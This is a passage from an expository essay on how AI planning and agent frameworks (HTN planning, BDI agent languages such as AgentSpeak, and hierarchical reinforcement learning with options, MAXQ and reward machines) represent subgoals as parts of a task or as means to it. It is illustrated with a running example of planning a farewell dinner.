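Geier and Bercher show that this makes planning easier in one important respect. Without task insertion, no algorithm can determine for every problem whether a solution exists. To prove this, they turn two context-free grammars into a planning problem whose actions must alternate between the grammars and match word for word. The problem has a solution only if the grammars have a sentence in common, and no algorithm can decide that in general. With task insertion, an algorithm can always determine whether there is a solution. If a compound task leads back to itself during decomposition, the planner can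 skip the loop and insert whichever of its actions the plan still needs. So if there is any solution, there is one with at most

*b*^|*C*| × (2^|*L*| + 1)

tasks, where *b* is the number of tasks in the largest method, |*C*| is the number of compound tasks and |*L*| is the number of facts. For a dinner model with six subtasks per method, one compound task and ten facts, the limit is 6 × 1,025, or 6,150 tasks. The proof works because methods have lost the power to exclude extra actions, which the definitional reading depends on.

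Geier and Bercher also say that compound tasks in Kambhampati's approach only help solve classical problems faster, because the problem has a goal but no initial task. This seems too strong, since where the *hierarchicalized* label applies, the methods rule out plans that a classical planner would accept.

A user can also state both a task and a goal. In *User-Centered Planning*, Bercher, Höller and colleagues describe problems with an initial plan to refine and a description of what must hold at the end. The manager could ask for the task "hold a farewell dinner" and separately require "meal shared" and "speech given". A planner with task insertion would then add the forgotten speech, because the goal requires it.

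### Giving compound tasks preconditions and effects

Many planners attach preconditions and effects to compound tasks as well as to actions. Bercher and colleagues give the example of moving an object, which decomposes into picking it up and placing it somewhere else. The precondition of "move" is that the object is at the old location, and its effects are that the object is at the new location and no longer at the old one. A modeller could similarly give "hold a farewell dinner" the effects "meal shared" and "speech given", so that the advisory reading no longer depends on guessing what the task is for.

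The methods should fit the declared effects, and researchers have proposed several *legality criteria* for checking this. Bercher and colleagues compare the following four, which also constrain preconditions.

| Criterion | What it requires for each declared effect |
|---|---|
| Downward compatibility | At least one subtask has the effect |
| Yang | At least one subtask has the effect, and any subtask that would undo it comes earlier |
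| Biundo and Schattenberg | The effect holds at the end whenever the subtasks run, without interruption, from a state that meets the task's preconditions |
| Young, Pollack and Moore | At least one subtask has the effect, and a chain of causal links connects it to a precondition of the task |

A method fails all four criteria if none of its subtasks makes "speech given" true. No criterion requires a booking as such. This is an improvement because the modeller can now specify what the dinner should include. But the criteria can't distinguish parts from means, because a subtask that produces an effect can be either. For example, flicking a switch is a means to its effect, "light on", while giving a speech, which has the effect "speech given", is part of a dinner with a speech.

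The *causal links* in the last criterion are more informative. Each one connects an action that produces a condition to a later action that needs it, and the planner prevents other actions from undoing that condition in between. For example, a link connects booking the table to eating together, which needs the table to be booked. A planner that combines causal links with decomposition, as Young, Pollack and Moore's does, can therefore connect an action to another action it supports, or to the compound task for which a method introduced it. Bercher and colleagues describe how other researchers have used both kinds of connection to explain plans to people. The booking can be explained in both ways, but the speech can be explained only by the method that introduced it.

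Causal links are the nearest that task-network planning comes to marking means separately. A causal link marks one step as a means to another, while a decomposition link can mark a step as either a part of the task or a means to it. But an action without a causal link isn't necessarily a part. The restaurant method might include a thank-you note to the chef because the assistant always sends one, even though no later step depends on it. Causal links can also mislead. In Kambhampati and colleagues' method for going by bus, one link protects the ticket from its purchase until the traveller gets off, so the ticket appears to be needed for getting off the bus.

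Kambhampati and colleagues also object that Young, Pollack and Moore's planner can make a condition true with either a compound action or one of the primitive actions inside it. To get a traveller to San Francisco, it could use "go by bus" or just "get out of the bus". If it used the second, the traveller would still have to get on somewhere, but could skip buying a ticket, a step the user wanted in the plan. The planner also searches some of the same plans twice.

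Their own planner considers the compound action first. Because going by train includes buying a ticket, the planner could send someone who only wants a ticket for a collection on a whole train journey. To prevent this, the modeller marks certain effects of a compound action as *primary*, and the planner uses the action only to achieve those. Being at the destination would be a primary effect of going by train, and having a ticket would not. Marking primary effects separates a compound action's purpose from its by-products, but it doesn't sort the subtasks into parts and means.

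Modellers can also leave out the preconditions and effects. Bercher and colleagues prove that any problem in the standard formalism has an equivalent that meets all four criteria and in which every compound task has empty preconditions and effects. Adding preconditions and effects therefore doesn't, in general, make it easier to determine whether a solution exists. The proof also shows that a model can meet all four criteria and still be open to both readings.

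### Working out what a task achieves

If nobody has stated the effects of a compound task, a program may be able to infer them. Olz, Biundo and Bercher (2021), in *Revealing Hidden Preconditions and Effects of Compound HTN Planning Tasks*, explain how for methods whose subtasks have a fixed order. Let *E*(*c*) be the set of states from which an agent can carry out the compound task *c* in at least one way, and let *R*ₛ(*c*) be the set of states in which it can end up after starting from state *s*. The *guaranteed* positive effects of *c* are the facts that hold in every possible final state, apart from those that already held in every possible starting state:

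(⋂ₛ post(*s*)) \ (⋂ₛ *s*), where post(*s*) is the intersection of all the states in *R*ₛ(*c*) and *s* ranges over *E*(*c*).

The *possible* positive effects are those that become true after at least one way of carrying out the task.

Their example is a truck that has to get to location C from A or B, either directly or through the other location. Being at C is a guaranteed effect. A *mandatory* precondition is a fact that holds in every state where the task is possible. This task has none, because the truck can start from either place. Being at A is enough to make the task possible, and so is being at B.

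For Ana's dinner, "meal shared" and "speech given" are guaranteed effects of the two methods, while "table booked" and "food cooked" are only possible ones. The calculation works rather like the bypass test, since it filters out anything that one of the methods omits. But "invitations sent" and "speech written" are means, and they are also guaranteed because both methods include them. If the modeller deleted the garden method, "table booked" would become guaranteed too, although the manager's idea of a farewell dinner would not change. Guaranteed effects are what the listed methods have in common, which may include much more than the end.

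The *angelic semantics* of Marthi, Russell and Wolfe also derives a description of a compound task from its possible outcomes. As Bercher and colleagues explain, these are all the states that any full decomposition of the task could produce. It is "angelic" because the agent chooses the decomposition, so a task is useful if at least one of these states satisfies the goal. This helps in finding means, because the planner can identify a task that could achieve a goal before working out the details. But a description based on final states leaves out what the activity consists of. For example, if the model only includes the traveller's location, a round trip to New York has the same description as staying at home.

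### Networks of goals

*Hierarchical goal networks* replace tasks with conditions throughout. A method breaks a goal into a series of subgoals, and the planner can achieve each one with further methods or ordinary actions. This suits the advisory reading, because the subgoals are suggested conditions to reach on the way to a goal fully specified in the model. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with Task Insertion and State Constraints* (Xiao et al., 2017) shows that task insertion with state constraints can cover a relaxed version of hierarchical goal network planning.

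If the goal is "meal shared and speech given", a method might list the subgoals "table booked", "meal shared" and "speech given". The links to these three look the same, but a program could distinguish them by comparing each subgoal with the goal. The meal and the speech are constituents of the goal because they appear in it, while the booked table must be listed for some other reason, most likely as a means.

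The comparison works only if the goal includes everything that matters. For the team that wants to cook for Ana as a present, the goal must include "food cooked by the team". If it included only "meal shared" and "speech given", the program would classify the cooking as a means, and the planner could replace it with a delivery.

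## What does a belief-desire-intention agent take on when it adopts a subgoal?

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent can act on an incomplete plan. It might send out the invitations to Ana's dinner before working out how to book a table. The ideas about what such an agent fills in later, and how firmly it sticks to those additions, come from Bratman's theory of how people plan.

### Partial plans

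In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives the example of intending to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday. He has settled on the flight, but not on when to leave the hotel or how to get to the airport. He will have to fill in the plan with "specifications of means, preliminary steps, and the like". If at any point he has decided less than he believes he needs to by then, his plans are *means-end incoherent*.

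When an agent fills in the details of a plan, it may be specifying what it already intends rather than finding a means to it. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, which turns Bratman's theory of intention into a design for artificial agents, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) describe an agent that decides to buy a book at a bookshop and leaves two questions for later: which route to take, and whether to pay with Visa or MasterCard. They treat both as questions about means. The journey is a means, since it happens before the purchase and makes it possible. But paying is part of buying the book, and paying with MasterCard is one way of paying, so the second answer specifies something the agent already intended. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, similarly says that general plans contain more precise sub-plans, although most of the steps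 in his own example, a trip to Japan, are means such as buying tickets.

An adopted plan affects later reasoning in the same ways whether it specifies a goal or is a means to it. Bratman and colleagues describe three effects: the agent has to work out how to carry out the plan, it stops considering anything incompatible with the plan, and it can usually assume in its other planning that it will do what it intends. For example, once the assistant intends there to be a speech, it must find a speaker, it won't hire a loud band for the same half-hour, and it can allow time for the speech when it books the table. Its plan to book the table affects its reasoning in the same three ways.

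The two relations have different consequences when the agent has to give something up. If an abandoned plan was the agent's means to an intended end, Bratman and colleagues expect the agent to search for other means. If the plan wasn't serving an intended end, the desire behind it may lead to a new plan when an opportunity arises. The first response suits the restaurant, but neither really suits the speech, because losing the speech means reconsidering the end, as in the breakdown test.

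An agent may also keep a means after finding a better one. Suppose a team-mate offers her garden on Thursday. The assistant would choose the garden if it were starting afresh, but it has already told seven people where to go and arranged their lifts. Bratman argues that it can be reasonable to keep an earlier intention when the trouble of reconsidering it outweighs the benefit of changing it. So if an agent sticks to a subgoal, that is poor evidence that the subgoal is part of its end.

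### How AgentSpeak(L) handles a subgoal

Anand Rao introduced the programming language AgentSpeak(L) in 1996. He wanted a small, logic-based language that kept the main features of the Procedural Reasoning System, which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky had introduced in 1987. The programmer supplies a library of plans. A "plan" here is not a finished sequence of actions, as in classical planning, but a rule for responding to an event:

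*event* : *context* ← *body*

The context is what the agent must believe before it can use the plan, and the body is a list of steps. A step can be an action, a test of the agent's beliefs, or an *achievement subgoal*, which has an exclamation mark in front of it. A plan for Ana's dinner might be:

+!farewell_dinner : table_free ← !team_invited ; !table_booked ; !meal_shared ; !speech_given

The plus sign means that the agent has just acquired the goal. It then goes through the following cycle:

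1. The agent selects an event, such as the manager's request for a dinner.
2. It finds the *relevant plans*, which are those written for that event. Here there is one for a restaurant and one for a garden.
3. It narrows these down to the *applicable plans*, whose contexts follow from its beliefs. The restaurant has a free table and the garden's owner hasn't agreed to anything, so only the restaurant plan is left.
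4. It picks an applicable plan. Since the request came from outside, the plan starts a new *intention*, which is a stack of plans with the one in progress on top.
5. It carries out the next step of the plan on top. If the step is an achievement subgoal, this creates a new event, and the agent repeats steps 2 to 4, except that it puts the chosen plan on top of the existing stack.
6. When the top plan has no steps left, the agent removes it and carries on with the plan below.

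The table shows the stack at two points in the week.

| | Tuesday, booking the table | Friday, giving the speech |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the stack | Ring the restaurant and ask for a table for seven | Ask for quiet and speak |
| Underneath | Restaurant plan, waiting for "table booked" | Restaurant plan, waiting for "speech given" |

The two stacks have the same structure. The agent can identify from either one which plan a subgoal came from, but not whether the subgoal helps to cause the dinner or is part of it. The order of the steps doesn't show which it is either, since the meal comes before the speech but isn't a means to it. AgentSpeak programmers call the plan chosen for an event the "intended means". The term fits ringing the restaurant, which is a means to having a table, but a plan's body can also include parts of the end.

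The exclamation mark in "!table_booked" is also a little misleading, because it makes the subgoal look like a state to bring about. The agent treats the subgoal as finished when it has carried out every step of the plan for it, without checking whether the table is booked. If the plan consists only of ringing the restaurant and leaving a message, the agent will go on to the meal whether or not anyone listens to the message.

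### Goals with conditions for success and failure

De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues (2002), in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, saw this as a general weakness of agent programming. Logical theories of agents described the states that agents want to reach, while the programming languages mostly described plans, or "goals-to-do". Their language, GOAL, represents the desired states directly and includes a *commitment strategy*, a rule for how an agent's goals depend on its beliefs.

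Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* (2002), wanted to keep both. On their account, a goal has a declarative aspect, which is a description of the state sought, and a procedural aspect, which is a set of plans for achieving it. They combine the two in a construct that can be written

Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*),

which means "achieve *s* by doing *P*, and fail if *f* becomes true". For the booking, *s* might be "table booked", *P* "contact the restaurant" and *f* "restaurant closed on Friday".

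The next table compares this with a bare subgoal, for which the agent has only the procedure. Rao's original definition did not specify what should happen when a plan fails, so the middle column describes what BDI systems typically do.

| What happens | Bare subgoal | Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent comes to believe *s* while doing *P* | It finishes *P* | It drops *P* and counts the goal as achieved |
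| *P* finishes, but the agent doesn't believe *s* | It moves on to the next step | It starts *P* again |
| The agent's way of doing *P* fails | It tries another applicable plan, and gives up if there isn't one | It does the same, but starts *P* again instead of giving up |
| The agent comes to believe *f* | It carries on with *P* | It drops *P* and gives up |

Everything in the right-hand column depends on what the agent believes. If a colleague says she has booked the table but forgot, the agent will drop the call. How long the agent keeps trying also depends on the choice of *f*. A restaurant that is open on Friday but never answers its telephone or emails doesn't meet the failure condition above, so the agent could go on trying it all week.

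Anand Rao and Georgeff had earlier distinguished three commitment strategies. An agent with *blind* commitment keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved it. A *single-minded* agent also drops the intention if it believes it can't succeed, and an *open-minded* agent drops it if it no longer has the underlying goal. Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*) is single-minded as long as *f* covers every way *s* could become impossible. An agent can have other reasons to drop or adopt a goal. *Dynamics of Declarative Goals in Agent Programming*, by van Riemsdijk, Dastani and colleagues, formalises several notions of dropping and adopting goals, along with possible motivations for each.

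The two kinds of subgoal are less distinct in practice than the table suggests. *Subgoal Semantics in Agent Programming* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Meyer, 2005) defines a declarative semantics for subgoals, compares it with the procedural semantics of 3APL, another agent language, and proves that a programmer can make 3APL's subgoals behave declaratively. *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, by Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, shows how to build several types of declarative goal from ordinary AgentSpeak plans. For the booking, a programmer could add a plan that does nothing if the agent already believes it has a table, end the other plans with a test for that belief, and have the agent adopt the subgoal again if the test fails.

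A programmer can also express a procedure as a success condition. If the agent records "restaurant rung" at the end of the call, that fact can serve as the success condition for ringing. The programmer can therefore write the same subgoal in either form, which is one reason to doubt that the form shows how the subgoal relates to the end.

### Looking ahead, and letting go of a subgoal

An AgentSpeak agent doesn't choose a plan for a subgoal until it reaches that subgoal. It may invite everyone on Monday and discover on Tuesday that none of its plans for getting a table works. In 2006 Sebastian Sardina, Lavindra de Silva and Lin Padgham addressed this by adding task-network planning to a BDI language. The agent's plan library can also serve as the planner's set of methods. Each subgoal is treated as a compound task, and the body of a plan for it gives the subtasks that replace it. The programmer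 marks part of the program for planning, and the agent starts on that part only if it can find a way to complete it.

This could prevent the premature invitations, but the agent learns nothing new about why the subgoals are there, because the planner works with the same plan bodies. The agent still can't tell that the speech is missing from a garden plan unless the dinner also has a success condition that includes a speech.

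*Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (Sardina and Padgham, 2007) combines ordinary event goals, declarative goals and planning goals in one language. In this language, an agent doesn't persist with a blocked subgoal if it has another way to achieve the higher-level goal that the subgoal was for. With the earlier construct, it could keep contacting the unresponsive restaurant even if the garden had become available.

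That is the right way to treat the booking, but it is riskier with the speech, because an agent that can't find a speaker might switch to a garden plan with no speech. The switch is fine if the higher-level goal is "meal shared", but it is a mistake if the goal is "meal shared and speech given", because the garden plan doesn't achieve that.

### Does a success condition turn a subgoal into a means?

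A success condition may seem to make a subgoal behave as a means, and a bare procedure may seem to make it behave as a constituent. If we want something only for its result, it shouldn't matter where the result comes from. An agent whose success condition is "table booked" will stop calling the restaurant when it learns that a colleague has already booked. But if an activity is part of what we want, we have to do it. A pianist who wants to play a sonata can't skip the slow movement just because the audience has already heard it, and an agent with a bare procedure doesn't skip steps either.

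Suppose the team decides on Thursday to hold the dinner in the garden. An agent with Goal(table booked, contact the restaurant, restaurant closed on Friday) keeps trying to book, because it still doesn't have a table. Its success condition would let it drop the call if the table came about some other way, but the bypass test concerns what it does if the dinner comes about some other way. So the condition correctly makes the call behave as a means to the table, but leaves open how the table is related to the dinner. *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) says that plans "are the means for achieving the goals", which also describes the step from a goal to its plan, not from a goal to its subgoals.

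It is better to put the condition one level up, by making the dinner's success condition "meal shared and speech given". The agent will then abandon any remaining work on the restaurant plan once both are true, but it can't count the dinner as achieved without a speech. The speech behaves as a constituent because it appears in the success condition of the goal above it, whether or not it has a success condition of its own.

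Even this comes too late for the booking, since the agent won't believe that the meal has been shared until Friday night. To stop the agent ringing on Thursday, a programmer needs to connect the subgoal to a reason. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's theory of intention does this with the *relativised* goal, which an agent keeps only as long as it believes some further condition. If "table booked" is relative to "the dinner is at the restaurant", the agent drops the goal when it stops believing that the dinner is there. This is about as close as BDI agents come to recording that a subgoal is a means. But an attached reason doesn't show that a subgoal is a means, since the speech could also be relative to something, such as "the manager wants a speech".

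Giving the speech its own success condition also doesn't turn it into a means. Suppose the agent has the goal "speech given at the dinner" and a plan to ask Tom, one of the team. If Ana's old boss gives a speech unprompted, the agent doesn't need to ask Tom. If Tom loses his voice, it can ask someone else. The condition sensibly lets the agent replace Tom but not the speech, which is still part of the dinner.

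Bare procedures are no more reliable. An agent with a bare procedure for booking may ring the restaurant after a colleague has already booked, and end up with two tables. It then treats the call as something to be done for its own sake. But if nobody answers, it tries the restaurant's website, which would make no sense if the call itself were the point. The agent also treats the speech as replaceable. If every plan for the speech fails, the restaurant plan fails too, and the agent tries the garden plan. Without a success condition for the dinner, it will accept an evening with no speech and never consult the manager. Ordinary failure handling replaces whatever has failed, as one should with a means, even when the subgoal is a constituent of the goal.

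A success condition sometimes leaves out how the result should come about. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, discusses two people who share an intention to travel to Boston together. Each intends the trip to happen partly through the other's own intention to go, which rules out throwing the other person into the boot of the car. The success condition "both in Boston" would allow such force. Similarly, when the team wants to cook for Ana, "food on the table" would allow a delivery. A bare procedure works better here because the agent keeps cooking, at least until something goes wrong.

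The surprise dinner fits neither form. "Ana doesn't know" is already true at the start of the week, so an agent that treated it as something to achieve would mark it as done on Monday and might then send her the invitation. Some agent languages have *maintenance goals* for conditions that should stay true over a period, and one of these would stop the agent from inviting her. The assistant could also use a maintenance goal as a means, such as keeping its telephone charged until it had booked the table.

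## What is a subgoal in hierarchical reinforcement learning?

The manager's wish to surprise Ana was hard to fit into a BDI agent's plans, but it is easy to express as a score. The manager could give the assistant 10 points for the dinner and take off 5 if Ana finds out beforehand. A reinforcement learner tries to maximise such scores, which are called *rewards*. *Hierarchical* reinforcement learning splits that job into subtasks, many of which have their own scores.

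### States, rewards and values

The usual model is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability *p*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, and the expected reward *r*(*s*, *a*) for taking that action. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. Later rewards may count for less, in which case the agent multiplies a reward by a discount rate *γ*, between 0 and 1, for each step it has to wait. If the agent always acts as well as possible, the values satisfy the *Bellman equation*:

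*V*(*s*) = max*ₐ* [*r*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* Σ*ₛ*′ *p*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′)]

The best action has the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. With a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, a state three steps from the goal has a value of −3.

### Options in the value equation

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) added options to this model. An option consists of a set of states in which the agent can start it, a policy, and a stopping rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. An option for opening a door might be available wherever there is a door. Its policy would be to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option would stop once the door was open. A single action counts as an option that always stops after one step.

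To plan with an option *o*, the agent needs two predictions. One is *r*(*s*, *o*), the discounted reward it can expect to collect while the option runs. The other is *p*(*s*′|*s*, *o*), the probability that the option stops in *s*′, discounted for the time it takes. Options then enter the equation in the same way as actions:

*V*(*s*) = max*ₒ* [*r*(*s*, *o*) + Σ*ₛ*′ *p*(*s*′|*s*, *o*) *V*(*s*′)]

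The separate *γ* has gone because the second prediction already includes it.

Sutton and colleagues tried this in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. They supplied eight options, each of which takes the agent from anywhere in a room to one of that room's two hallways. When the goal was itself a hallway, the planner had a complete and optimal policy after two rounds of updates, because it could work room by room. With single actions, accurate values had spread only two cells from the goal after the same two rounds. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the planner needed single actions as well as the hallway options.

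The same hallway option can take the agent to its goal in one problem and only partway there in another. Its starting states, policy and stopping rule are the same in both, so the definition of an option doesn't specify whether the stopping point is the goal or a means to it.

### Why an option's worth is instrumental

There is nevertheless a good argument that choosing an option is never a specificatory refinement of the overall task:

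1. The agent's end is a high expected total of reward. The reward function covers every action in every state, so it already determines which of two policies does better from a given starting point.
2. This leaves nothing for the agent to specify. "A farewell dinner" left it open whether there should be a speech, but a complete reward function has already fixed how many points an evening gets with a speech and how many without.
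3. Adding options to the model doesn't change any of the rewards. It doesn't raise the best achievable total either, since an agent can do just as well with single actions.
4. An option can therefore be worth choosing only for the reward it brings, either while it runs or through the state in which it leaves the agent.

The fourth step needs care because the total includes reward that arrives while an option runs. Suppose the manager gives 5 points for the speech. If we treat reward as a signal that the environment sends after each action, giving the speech is a means to 5 points. But we could also read the points as a record of what the manager wants, which makes the speech part of the end. On that reading, *r*(*s*, *o*) measures what an option contributes as part of the end, and the other term measures what it contributes as a means. The booking earns no points by itself, so all its worth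 is in the other term.

Whether this separates parts from means depends on when the manager awards the points. She could want the same evening as before but award all the points when everyone goes home, provided there has been a meal and a speech. The meal and the speech would then earn nothing while they were happening, just like the booking.

If an option is worth only the reward it brings, the agent should abandon it when something else would bring more. Sutton and colleagues proved that an agent that interrupts an option whenever choosing again has a higher value than continuing never does worse, on average, than one that always finishes its options, and does better if there is any chance of such an interruption. In their example, an agent crosses an open space using seven options, each of which leads to a landmark. It took 600 steps when it went all the way to each landmark, and 474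 when it could interrupt options and cut corners. The best possible route took 425. The landmarks fail the bypass test, as means should, because the agent doesn't need to reach one if it can get to the goal without it.

### MAXQ and the pseudo-reward

The hallway options came with policies that took the shortest path. In MAXQ, a method from 1998, the programmer supplies the subtasks and the agent learns how to carry them out. Dietterich (2008), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, defines a subtask by three things:

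- a termination condition, which divides states into those where the subtask is still going on and those where it has ended
- the actions and smaller subtasks that the agent may use
- a *pseudo-reward*, which states how desirable each possible ending is.

The pseudo-reward is usually 0 if the subtask ends well and negative if it ends badly. It affects what the agent learns to do in the subtask, but it doesn't count towards the real total reward.

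Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a five-by-five grid. The taxi must collect a passenger from one of four places and take them to another. Each action costs 1 point and a delivery earns 20. The whole task has two main subtasks, getting the passenger and delivering the passenger, and both use a third, driving to a given place. MAXQ splits the value of choosing subtask *a* within a larger task *i* into two parts:

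*Q*(*i*, *s*, *a*) = *V*(*a*, *s*) + *C*(*i*, *s*, *a*)

*V*(*a*, *s*) is the reward the agent can expect during the subtask, and *C*(*i*, *s*, *a*) is the reward it can expect after that, until the larger task ends. Suppose the taxi is one square from the passenger. Getting the passenger takes one move and one pick-up, which lose the agent 2 points, so *V* is −2. Delivering them then takes seven moves and one put-down, which leaves 12 of the 20 points, so *C* is 12. The total is −2 + 12 = 10.

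For the sake of uniformity, the taxi has to pick the passenger up and put them down even if they are already at their destination. So the task is to *make a delivery*, not just to have the passenger in the right place, and picking the passenger up is part of making a delivery. In the equation, though, the pickup looks like any other means, because the taxi loses 1 point for it and reaches a state from which it can earn 20. As with chopping the nuts for a salad, the numbers are consistent with calling the step either a part of the task or a means to it.

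While the taxi is learning to pick up the passenger, it ignores the passenger's destination. It tries to maximise the real reward up to the pick-up plus any pseudo-reward for how the subtask finishes. The pseudo-reward therefore makes having the passenger on board the agent's end during this subtask, even though it is useful only for the delivery.

### A room with two doors

This can lead the agent to do a subtask well and the whole task badly. Suppose a robot has to get from one room to a goal in the next, and loses 1 point for each step. The near door is 3 steps from the robot and 8 from the goal. The far door is 5 steps from the robot and 2 from the goal. The programmer defines one subtask, "leave the room", which ends at either door, and a second for reaching the goal from there.

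| | Near door | Far door |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to the door | 3 | 5 |
| Steps from the door to the goal | 8 | 2 |
| Steps in all | 11 | 7 |
| Subtask score if both doors have a pseudo-reward of 0 | −3 | −5 |
| Subtask score if the pseudo-rewards are −8 and −2 | −11 | −7 |

If both doors have a pseudo-reward of 0, the robot learns to take the near door, because −3 is better than −5. Its whole route then takes 11 steps, although the route through the far door takes only 7. Dietterich calls such a policy *recursively optimal*, meaning that each subtask's policy is the best one given the policies of the smaller subtasks it uses. A *hierarchically optimal* policy earns the highest total reward of all the policies that the hierarchy allows. Here it takes the 7-step route, since the hierarchy requires the robot to leave the room but doesn't restrict which door it uses. That route is also the best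 one without any hierarchy. If the programmer had only allowed the robot to leave by the near door, the 11-step route would have been hierarchically optimal too.

MAXQ's learning algorithm converges to a recursively optimal policy. The advantage is that the agent can learn a subtask once and reuse it in different contexts, as the taxi does with driving to a given location. A policy for leaving the room would be harder to reuse if it depended on where the goal was.

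In the last row of the table, each door's pseudo-reward equals the value of being at that door, and the robot correctly takes the far one. From this starting point, it would do so whenever the far door's pseudo-reward was more than 2 points higher than the near door's, but only the true difference of 6 gives the right choice from everywhere in the room. Nobody knows the true values until they have solved the rest of the problem, so an algorithm that Dean and Lin published in 1995 guesses them, solves the hierarchy, revises the guesses and repeats. It reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, but it isn't always faster than solving the original problem without a hierarchy.

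The pseudo-rewards of −8 and −2 in effect turn "leave the room" into "leave the room by the far door if it isn't much further". This specifies the subgoal, but the reason for specifying it that way is causal, since the far door is closer to the goal. Similarly, going from "a booked table" to "a table for seven at half past seven" specified a means. So specification does have a place in hierarchical reinforcement learning, where the programmer has to decide what counts as a good ending to each subtask.

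A careless ending can make the robot loop for ever, not just take four extra steps. In Dietterich's example, the robot can also move back towards the first room, and the subtask for the second room ends when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most places in the second room, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back to the first room, leaves it, and repeats the cycle without reaching the goal, even though each subtask succeeds every time. The remedy is to count only the goal as a good ending for the second room. In practice, Dietterich gave bad endings a large fixed penalty, such as −100.

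### Rewards with parts

The argument that a complete reward function leaves nothing to specify applies to the agent. Somebody had to write the function, and may have had to decide what a farewell dinner consists of. The agent normally can't see those decisions because it receives only the resulting numbers.

Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, propose showing the reward function to the agent. Since users usually have to program the reward anyway, they can write it as a *reward machine*, a finite-state machine that specifies the reward's structure. A machine for Ana's dinner could start in a state called "no meal yet" and move to "meal shared" once the team has eaten. It would give 10 points for a speech after the meal and none for a speech before it. An ordinary reward function could make this distinction only if the environment's state recorded whether the meal had taken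 place.

The meal and the speech are parts of the sequence this machine rewards. An agent given the machine can split the task where the machine changes state, and learn separately how to get to the meal and how to get from there to the speech. The booking doesn't appear in the machine, so the agent has to learn on its own that it needs a table. If the team moves to the garden, the table no longer matters, but the machine stays the same. In their experiments, Toro Icarte and Klassen found that agents that used the structure of the reward learned from less experience and ended up with better policies.

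A programmer could still put a means into the machine by adding "table booked" as a stage before the meal. The agent would then get no reward for a dinner in the garden unless it had booked a table that nobody needed. In a task network the same mistake would restrict which plans the planner could return, but here it changes the goal itself, because the agent has no other information about what the manager wants.

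Unlike task networks, reward machines can also describe only regular sets, as classical planning problems do. For example, a reward machine couldn't make a reward depend on toasts being followed by the same number of replies, however many toasts there are.

### Keeping the original reward in the subtask

Many subtasks in reinforcement learning ignore the original reward altogether, for instance by asking only for the shortest path to a doorway. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this produces options that are of little use for planning. In a *reward-respecting* subtask, the agent collects the original reward until it stops, and then receives a stopping value that takes account of how good the final state is for the main task. For a subtask of attaining some feature, such as being in the hallway, the stopping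 value is

*z*(*s*) = *v*(*s*) + (*w̄* − *w*) *x*(*s*)

Here *v*(*s*) is the estimated value of the state on the main task, *x*(*s*) is how strongly the state has the feature, and *w* is the feature's current weight in the estimate. The *bonus weight* *w̄* is one of the higher values that *w* takes over time, so the second term is a bonus for stopping where the feature is present.

An experiment tested this in a grid with two rooms joined by a hallway. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and each step through a field on the direct route to the hallway gave a reward of −1. The shortest-path option went straight through the field, and the reward-respecting option went around it. A planner with the reward-respecting option found good policies much faster than one with only single actions. A planner with the shortest-path option was slower than one with only single actions, although it eventually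 found good policies too.

With a bonus weight of 1, the reward-respecting option also treats the hallway much as one should treat a means. If the agent is in the second room and close to the goal, the option takes it straight to the goal instead of back to the hallway. But when Sutton and colleagues raised the bonus weight to 100, the option took the shortest path to the hallway, through the field. With a weight of 10, its behaviour was in between. The larger the bonus, the more the agent behaves as if the hallway were worth reaching for its own sake.

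The two-door example shows why the stopping value matters. The robot's original subtask included the penalty for each step on the way to a door but ignored the reward that would follow. Stopping values of −8 for the near door and −2 for the far door would correct this. A small bonus for the near door would then do no harm, but a bonus of more than 4 would raise its score above the far door's −7 and send the robot the long way round again.

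Sutton and colleagues advise against leaving out the bonus and using the estimated values alone, because the subtask would then be nearly the same as the main task, and solving it would probably add nothing. The bonus also lets the agent prepare an option for times when the feature is worth more than it is now. A separate subtask may therefore be useful partly because the agent will pursue the subgoal somewhat beyond its current worth.

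### How an agent finds its own subgoals

In these examples a person chose the subgoals. In *option discovery*, an algorithm constructs the options from data. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) review these methods in *Discovering Temporal Structure* and find that many give each option its own objective, usually a reward internal to the agent. For example, a robot might identify grasping an object as a useful subgoal, reward itself whenever it is holding the object, and learn separately when grasping helps with its current task. The internal reward has the same role as Dietterich's pseudo-reward.

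One family of methods looks for *bottlenecks*, which are small sets of states that the agent must pass through to reach a larger region, such as a doorway or the moment of picking up a key. In 2001, McGovern and Barto proposed finding them by comparing successful and unsuccessful attempts. As Klissarov and colleagues explain, the method gives each state a score called its *diverse density*:

DD(*s*) = ∏ *P*(*s* in a successful attempt) × ∏ [1 − *P*(*s* in an unsuccessful attempt)]

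The products cover all the recorded attempts, so a doorway that the agent passes whenever it succeeds and never when it fails scores well. The starting point scores lower because it also appears in every failed attempt. Other methods treat the states as a network and look for places where only a few connections link two dense regions.

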